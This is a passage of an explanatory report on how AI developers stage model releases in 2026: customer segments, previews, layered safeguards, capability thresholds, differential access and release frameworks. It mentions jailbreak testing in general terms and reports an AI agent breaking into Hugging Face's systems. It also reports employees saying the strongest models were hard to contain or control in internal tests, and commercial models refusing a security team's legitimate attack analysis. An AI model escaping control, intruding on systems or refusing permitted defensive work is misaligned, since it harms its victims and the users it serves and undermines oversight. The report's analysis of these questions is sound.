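# How AI developers decide which customers get new models first

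## What a model release is and who the customers are

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. The models covered here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and images and produce text, code or actions on a computer. The strongest public ones come from three American companies: OpenAI (the GPT models and the ChatGPT app), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). In 2026, each company at first limited at least one of its best models to a small group of approved organisations, while everyone else waited or got something weaker.

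In a staged release, a developer deliberately gives a model to some customers before others. It divides customers into segments and treats everyone in a segment alike. Segments include vetted security teams, businesses, government agencies, paying subscribers, and free users. A release involves four decisions that the developer can make separately: who gets access, through which product, in which version, and under what conditions.

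### Four choices in one launch

In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two versions differ in their safeguards, meaning the training, filters, account checks and monitoring that stop or limit harmful use. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers detect the request and pass it to Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 handles hacking questions itself for its approved users.

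Access also depended on which product a customer used. Customers who pay by usage, either on certain Enterprise plans or through the API, which lets other companies' software use a model, had full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Subscribers had it included in their plans only until June 22. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them extra credits to use it until there was enough computing capacity to include it in their plans again.

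Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Customers also had to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when they reached the models through another company's service. This rules out zero data retention, under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers.

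These choices trade off against each other. Anthropic could open Fable 5 to everyone because it had limited the version everyone got. It acknowledged that the filters were stricter than it wanted and that, for the time being, most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model, including harmless ones. It said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a filter, but that is an average over all users, and a working biologist would presumably have triggered one far more often.

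### Products and the segments they serve

| Product | Examples | Main segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat app, free plan | ChatGPT Free | Free users |
| Chat app, paid plan | ChatGPT Plus and Pro, Google AI Pro and Ultra | Paying subscribers |
| Managed workspace | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise | Businesses |
| API | OpenAI API, Claude API, Gemini Developer API | Developers, and businesses that build their own software |
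| Coding tools | OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity | Developers and subscribers |
| Another company's cloud | Microsoft Azure, AWS Bedrock | Businesses that already buy computing there |
| Separate government systems | Cloud services authorised under FedRAMP, the US programme for federal agencies | Government agencies |

Products and customer segments don't match exactly. Google sells Gemini Enterprise by the seat, from $30 a month, but it also offers developers a free API tier with limited access to certain models, so a "developer" may not be a paying customer. One launch can also cover most of the segments in the table. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it named selected organisations first, then the paid ChatGPT plans, its own API, Azure and Bedrock.

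Astra is also an example of a model that the same customer could use in some products but not others. Plus subscribers could use it in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode, but Notebookcheck reported that the newest model in the ordinary chat window was still its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A day after the launch, OpenAI's head of Codex wrote that the rollout had reached Plus, but subscribers still did not find Astra in the ordinary chat window.

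Whether free users have GPT-5.6 depends on which size of the model and which product you mean. The model comes in three sizes: Sol is the strongest, Terra is in the middle, and Luna is the cheapest to run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan get Luna in the chat app and Terra in Codex, but don't get Sol in either.

In business workspaces, the customer's own administrators may also control which models their staff can use, so an employee on an eligible plan may still not see a new model after its launch date.

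### The vocabulary of a launch

A limited preview is a period in which only named or approved organisations can use a model. OpenAI opened one for GPT‑5.6 Sol on June 26, through the API and Codex only, with ChatGPT to follow (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Next Web reported that 20 partners received access (*OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners*, 2026). The preview ended on July 9, when OpenAI began rolling Sol out to the public (Quartz, 2026).

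"Preview" has an older meaning in the software business that is easy to confuse with the newer one. At Google Cloud, a preview is a product that customers may test before it is finished, with no promise of technical support, and the stage lasts about six months on average. The limited previews of 2026 had more to do with whether the customer, or the world, was prepared for the product than with whether it was finished.

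A model is generally available when any customer on an eligible plan can use it without individual approval. This may not include free users. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available in July 2026, but free users still do not have it in ChatGPT.

Developers usually layer safeguards because they expect any single one to fail. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests and added classifiers that check an answer as the model generates it. In riskier cases, the system can pause while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to withhold the output. Flagged activity can also trigger a review of the whole account. OpenAI warned preview users that these safeguards would sometimes block or delay legitimate work, particularly in security, where attack and defence can look alike at first.

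A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by disguising the purpose of a request. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts or contexts. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. Attackers who adapt are harder to stop. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

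A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger protections before release. OpenAI has one called Cyber Critical. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this threshold because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the critical level, according to the news site it-daily. OpenAI still released Astra to paying customers within days, so crossing a threshold does not necessarily prevent a release.

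A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class as Mythos 5, was the first the company had written for a model it was not putting on general sale. Anthropic says in a footnote that its formal safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. It did so because of the model's hacking skills, and made that decision outside its system of thresholds. A reader who checks only which thresholds a model has crossed will therefore miss some of the reasons for a restricted release.

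### From GPT-2 to "paying customers first"

Staged release of language models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it first published a version with only 117 million parameters. It released a larger version in May, another in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

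Those stages differ from the ones developers use now. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages based mainly on model size, and anyone could download each size once it was out. Only the selected partners in AI and security research, who got the two largest versions early, resemble today's customer segments.

Some researchers immediately called the plan a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review reported. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. A survey by its partners at Cornell University had also found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. The nine months without strong evidence of misuse don't show whether staging worked, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or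 GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Other groups had also released larger language models before the last stage, and OpenAI released the full model partly to give the field a complete test case.

In June 2020, OpenAI changed how it released models. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers use it through an API, in what OpenAI (2020) called "a private beta rather than general availability". The company said that sales would pay for research, that smaller firms could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and that an API let it respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a model it had given away. Applicants needed approval to use the API, and OpenAI reviewed each finished product, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who its end users were.

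OpenAI received far more applications for access than it approved, with tens of thousands submitted by September (OpenAI, 2020). According to *GPT-3 for All*, developers had built just over 300 apps by spring 2021, and Microsoft later offered the model to selected customers of its Azure cloud. The waitlist lasted until November 18, 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up directly, which it said its progress on safeguards had made possible. Open sign-up came 17 months after first access, compared with 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol.

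As chat apps with subscriptions spread, companies settled into a simpler order, giving paid plans and developers access first and free users access later. They did this with features as well as models. Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, from May 2025, describes bringing the company's assistant to the Chrome browser first for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. The practice continued with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which reached the same two paid plans on October 13, 2026 (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*).

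### April 2026

Under that habit, a customer could pay to be among the first to get a new model. That changed for one leading model on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to partners working on cyber defence. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company as saying it might offer similar models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

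Willison thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade. In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote that the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", and compared the case to GPT-2. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months later with the new filters, as it had said it would. A marketing campaign might have followed the same timetable, so the dates alone don't show whether publicity was a motive.

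OpenAI and Google soon began giving some models first to selected customers, who needed more than the ability to pay. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June, at the request of the US government. It did the same in September with GPT-6 Astra, which went first to members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, 9to5Mac reported. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October. It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Consumers needed AI Ultra, a plan that starts at $100 a month in the US, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.

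### Why open-weight models are different

All of this depends on the developer running the model on computers that it or a partner controls. This arrangement is usually called structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it as the power to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. A developer gives up that power when it releases an open-weight model, because it publishes the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who has the file can run it.

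*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places releases on a six-step scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted, API and downloadable access in between. A developer can move a model towards the open end at any time, but moving it back is hard because the developer cannot recall copies. Approving each person who downloads the weights creates a barrier, but Solaiman calls such gating unreliable because an approved user can pass the file on. Users who have the weights can also weaken or remove the safety filters.

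A developer can still stage an open-weight release before publication, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, though the weights can leak early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Some people can't afford to run a large model even after it is published, because it needs expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of chips. This barrier excludes people by budget, regardless of what they want the model for, and it is getting lower. People can rent the hardware, and smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer. Once a model runs on someone's own machine, its developer has little or no way to see how that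 person uses it.

Open-weight models also limit what a staged release of a closed model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025. If the gap stays that small, a developer that reserves a dangerous ability for defenders gives them a head start of months before attackers may be able to download something similar elsewhere.

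## Choosing which customers come first

A head start of a few months helps only if the right people get it. A developer has to decide who they are and how long everyone else waits. The seven factors below often favour different customers.

| Factor | Customers it moves forward | Customers it holds back | Do developers give it as a reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of misuse | Those the developer can identify and monitor | Anonymous and free users | Yes |
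| Head start for defenders | Makers of widely used software, operators of infrastructure | Everyone else | Yes |
| Useful feedback | The developer's own staff, then businesses with demanding work | Nobody for long | Yes |
| Computing capacity | Small groups, customers who pay by usage | Subscribers on a flat fee, free users | Sometimes |
| Legal readiness | Customers the developer may lawfully serve, often American ones | Foreign customers, customers who need zero data retention | Sometimes |
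| Revenue and contracts | Businesses, cloud partners, subscribers to expensive plans | Free users | Rarely; outsiders infer it |
| Rivals' timing | Customers a rival might win over | Nobody | Rarely; outsiders infer it |

### Reasons developers give

Anthropic said it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the risk of misuse. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the programme that gave the model to cyber defenders, said that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm. OpenAI puts more weight on the user. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk also depends on who is using a model, what evidence there is that they can be trusted, and how much access they have.

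Concern about misuse doesn't always lead developers to give security teams access first. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, two weeks later, opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for security work, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The security version came later because it was riskier and required vetting.

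The risk of misuse explains why some customers wait, but Anthropic chose which defenders went first by how much damage an attack on their code would do. It did so because, as its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) explains, it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. For most of the partners it picked, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes the same priority at Amazon's cloud business, which offered the model to an allow-list of customers and favoured internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers. In February, OpenAI had given a reason similar to Anthropic's for Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted access programme for security work. It expected many models with hacking skills,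 including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon.

Developers that want feedback have a reason to give a new model first to people close to them. Staff at OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for weeks before its launch. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had its own test results on launch day, so it must have had the model earlier too. But a developer finds most of a filter's false alarms only when people with all kinds of jobs start using the model, which is an argument for releasing it widely. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said that Fable 5's filters should divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued after launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

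Anthropic cited computing capacity as its reason for planning to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 after June 22. It is less clear whether capacity also limited the release of Mythos Preview in April. Miraflow, an AI vendor, quotes Anthropic as calling the model "very expensive to serve". *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026), published on launch day, argued that the constraint was mainly hardware, presented as a safety measure. High running costs would explain a small launch at a high price, but not why Anthropic gave places to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, when it could have sold those places to the highest bidders.

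The evidence on legal readiness mostly concerns governments. *The Price of Entry to the Frontier*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), describes two cases from the summer. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, and customers outside the United States lost Fable 5 for about three weeks after an export order. In both cases a government changed who had access, rather than a developer choosing its first customers because their paperwork was ready. OpenAI came closer to making that kind of choice with its permissive cyber models. It warned that customers who need zero data retention might not get full access, particularly through another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of who is using the model and why. A bank with strict data rules might have to wait for that reason alone.

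### Reasons outsiders infer

OpenAI's launch of Astra is consistent with a concern for revenue, but also with other explanations. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that the model began reaching Business customers and the $100 and $200 Pro plans a day after selected organisations got it. Plus subscribers started getting it at about the same time, so we can infer little from the order among the paying plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to subscribers frustrated by the wait, and the company reset their usage limits as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

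On launch day OpenAI also began offering Astra through Microsoft's Limited Access Program, so Microsoft's approved customers didn't have to wait behind OpenAI's own. A contract may have required this, but OpenAI may also have welcomed Microsoft's help with vetting.

The timing of Fable 5 has attracted more suspicion. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a public release would need. It released Fable 5 on June 9. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to start earning money from its best model. Still, Anthropic can't have built and tested the filters in seven days, so the work must have been well under way by June 2.

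A customer can also lose access because of its commercial ties. Tunguz recounts that after SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's API access on November 12. OpenAI cited its experience of Elon Musk's companies breaching contracts, and Cursor's own record as a user of the models was apparently not the reason.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber one week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presents the release as OpenAI's answer to Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic, and Trusted Access for Cyber had been running since February, so Anthropic's launch may have affected the release date but probably wasn't the reason for the plan. In September OpenAI gave Astra the same API price as Fable 5, which suggests the two companies wanted the same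 customers but is weak evidence about the timing of either release.

### From staged release to differential access

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes how OpenAI used findings from the smaller versions of GPT-2 to decide what to do with the larger ones. Solaiman found no standard interval between release stages, but wrote that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. GPT-5.6 Sol's preview lasted 13 days, which is long enough to watch for attacks on the safeguards but too short to study effects on society.

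The next idea, structured access, shifted attention from the model to the terms on which people use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) says a developer has to restrict what users can do with a system and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Once a developer can do both, it can give two customers different abilities from the same model at the same time.

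Structured access doesn't tell a developer which customers to favour. *Differential access* is an attempt to answer that for cyber security. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines it as shaping access so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, and sets out three approaches:

- **Promote access** suits lower-risk abilities. The developer opens them widely and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them.
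- **Manage access** suits medium-risk abilities. The developer checks who users are, controls which functions they get and gives priority to defenders whose work protects others.
- **Deny by default** suits the highest-risk abilities. Only a few defenders get in, after strict vetting and under continuous monitoring.

Mythos Preview fits the third approach, and Trusted Access for Cyber mostly fits the second. The choice depends on the model's abilities, the developer's goal and the defender's "level", the report's term for the combination of how important a defender is and how well it can use such tools securely. A defender often has one of these qualities without the other. Hospitals, for example, are critical and criminals attack them constantly, but many lack the staff to run an advanced security model safely.

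The report criticises developers for looking mainly at how people could misuse an ability, without checking which defenders could safely adopt it. If attackers can get a similar ability elsewhere while defenders can't, organisations become steadily more exposed, which the report calls an "offensive overhang". A more recent proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, applies similar tests beyond cyber security, in areas such as aviation and finance. It would grant access to the most capable systems according to need, the organisation's responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, and make every use traceable to someone accountable.

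### How long a head start is worth

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders get it first and fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. Each flaw fixed before attackers get the model adds 1 unit of benefit. Each week of delay loses 20 units of benefit, because everyone else goes without the model.

| Weeks of head start | Flaws fixed in the latest week | Flaws remaining | Total benefit minus cost of delay |
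| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 80 |
| 6 | 59 | 531 | 349 |
| 8 | 48 | 430 | 410 |
| 12 | 31 | 282 | 478 |
| 16 | 21 | 185 | 495 |
| 20 | 14 | 122 | 478 |

Waiting another week is worthwhile as long as it fixes more than 20 flaws, which stops being true after about 15 or 16 weeks. The total peaks at week 16, but releasing a week earlier or later changes it by less than two units. The developer releases with about 185 flaws remaining, because they would take so long to fix that the harm from the delay would outweigh the benefit.

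If an open-weight model reaches the same ability at the end of week six, attackers can use it, and holding back the first model no longer protects anything. The best head start then drops from 16 weeks to six, and its value from 495 units to 349. A developer that still waited 16 weeks would end up with only 149 units, because the ten extra weeks of delay would subtract 200 and add no protection.

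A rival company's equally good model makes less difference if the company also vets its users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Suppose only some attackers can get the rival's model, so flaws fixed after week six are worth half a unit each. Waiting is then worthwhile until week nine, though the three extra weeks add only about 12 units. How long to wait depends on when attackers can use the ability, which may be well after a competitor first has it.

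The answer also depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. If they fix 5% a week, the best wait is slightly longer, at 18 weeks. If they fix 2%, they fix 20 flaws in the first week, which only just makes up for the delay, so there is no point in waiting. In practice, by May 22, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, so these figures don't give a weekly rate, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

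A developer can also reduce the loss from waiting by splitting the model into versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If holding back only the hacking skills caused a loss of 5 units a week, the head start in the example would be worth extending to 29 weeks.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the case without a rival in more detail. A lab first chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new AI model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then race over each flaw, trying one step a week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. A better AI model raises each side's chance of completing a step.

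When the attacker and defender both switched from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the attack frequency in the simulation rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender was barely better off. The defender has more steps to complete, and AI doesn't make users install patches any faster. Giving the defender a head start with Mythos Preview brought the attack frequency back down to 0.27. The best head start was 24 weeks.

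That number is much less reliable than the general result. GPT-5.1 estimated the chances of success by playing a panel of five imaginary security experts. The researchers had no public data on the losses from delay, so they picked a value from the range in which a temporary head start comes out best. The best head start falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw to race over instead of two. The researchers also assumed that the attacker has no other source of the new model, an assumption that made a large difference in the invented example.

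Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes those other sources, such as theft, resellers and foreign open-weight models. The chance that the chosen defenders have protection in place before attackers get a substitute, and before the public release, is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute (both per year), and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. Extending it for ever would not help, because the chance can never exceed one in nine. Commey's advice is to tie the period to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, since a date on the calendar doesn't show that anyone is safer.

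Nobody has measured μ or λ. The nearest evidence on attackers, which Commey cites, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Four months is about 17 weeks, so in the invented example a matching open-weight model would arrive just after the best release date. A state could get a model much sooner by stealing it, and a petty criminal without the hardware might take longer.

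### Who loses when others go first

Early access can help large firms pull further ahead. Project Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, as well as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Months with a model that smaller security firms can't use could help CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks win new customers as well as protect their existing ones. Commey points out that restricting access also protects a developer's subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the developer, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so a developer may restrict access more than is good for society. A company can also release a model openly for selfish reasons, such as to undercut a competitor, and leave others to deal with the misuse.

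Anthropic argues that fixing code that many others rely on protects people far beyond its partners. This is a good argument for starting with large suppliers, but it doesn't settle how long the rest should wait. In June, the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had about 50 partners at the time and was adding roughly 150.

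OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed using objective criteria and automated identity checks for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. Yet OpenAI still released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and launched Astra with selected organisations, so the two companies differ less in practice than in principle when releasing their most capable models.

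Allies and small defenders have a related complaint about access. At first, Amazon's customers could use Mythos Preview only in one US data-centre region. Anthropic's June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and the company promised to expand access much further. For defenders outside such programmes, a public model's safeguards can hinder them during an emergency. In July an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself.

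Anthropic has offered outsiders a partial substitute by releasing a scanning product based on its public models and sharing some of its partners' tools with qualifying security teams. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes a more ambitious arrangement for the highest-risk abilities, in which a government or other trusted operator keeps control of the model and uses it to test other organisations' defences. A hospital could then learn where it is vulnerable without running the model, though it would still need someone to fix the problems the test found.

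Some critics think the talk of danger is partly advertising. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost none of the flaws found had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic had already explained in May that publishing details before users have installed a patch would help attackers, and that it was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period.

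Schneier's argument about the model's ability is weak. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found over ten times as many flaws with it as with Opus 4.6. The complaint about patches is harder to dismiss. Keeping details secret for 90 days is normal, but until they are released, outsiders must take the benefits of early access largely on trust. Proving that the model is dangerous also doesn't rule out publicity as a motive, since a model can be both dangerous and good for publicity.

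### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also decide that no outside customer should get a model. *Asymmetry by Design* treats this as the extreme form of deny by default, with access only for the developer and perhaps governments. By late 2026, the question was under debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests (Mills, November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

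Some of the staff wanted to reserve future frontier models for use inside the companies, some thought the safety problems could be solved, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

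The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point. OpenAI's investigation traced it mainly to an unreleased research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from this that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies deploy their models. Internal use keeps a model away from ordinary criminals unless someone steals it, but it does little to prevent what worries these employees most, which is the model itself getting out of control.

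Withholding a model from everyone also gives outside defenders nothing to prepare with. In the simulation by Landolt and colleagues, this leaves both sides with the previous generation, so defenders gain no advantage. If another company then releases an equally capable model, defenders face it without a head start.

The developer, meanwhile, keeps the benefits of the model for its own research and products. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and a rule against outside release wouldn't remove that temptation if the company could still profit from using the model itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a stricter limit, under which nobody should build or deploy a system above a certain level of capability, whatever the access scheme. That is closer to the position of the staff who want to stop training.

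Some people think companies could take a middle course by keeping their most capable models to themselves and selling narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit without direct access to the models. Developers would still have to decide which products to offer first, and to whom.

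## Safety testing by the developer and outside evaluators

After choosing its first customers, a developer still has to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Testers measure the model's dangerous abilities, and the company compares the results with capability thresholds it set in advance. Engineers build safeguards based on that comparison. Other testers then try to break the safeguards (red-teaming), and the engineers fix the weaknesses those testers find. Senior staff decide whether to release the model, and the company records its findings and the reasons for the decision.

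Tests can underestimate a model's abilities because a refusal gets the same mark as not knowing the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra scored 63%, below the warning level of 80%, which was based on how experts had done. But it had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which makes sense because an attacker might get past the refusals.

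Testers also give the model tools, computing time and repeated attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What each company requires before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one that reaches Critical could create a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

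OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI committed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified these safeguards. The omission mattered little until a model came close to the Critical threshold.

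OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews the evidence. When OpenAI introduced these rules, it explained that the group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a board committee.

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in the first version of its policy, promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

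Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, including when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. It also promises to delay when all its rivals with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks and Anthropic can't yet do the same. But it admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether these situations apply. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to rely on the promise, even if the argument about pausing alone is right.

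Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, which helps explain why the decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview fell outside them.

The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It doesn't write one for each launch, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Report and any release that depends on it. If a major part of the report's argument is that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board, must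 also approve the report.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment. Google can then release a model that has reached a threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. A model that is too risky to release to everyone might therefore be acceptable to release to 50 organisations.

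Google allows low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, before the full assessment if the responsible body inside the company accepts the remaining risk. According to an analysis by ConductAtlas, general availability requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case, which is a written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Another analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement.

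| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Threshold for cyber abilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main condition for release | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Benefits justify the risks | Remaining risk is acceptable for this deployment |
| Use of rivals' models in the argument | Not part of the main condition | Allowed, with extra approval if important | Allowed |
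| Who signs off | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |

All three conditions depend on words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable", and in each case people inside the company decide what those words mean.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

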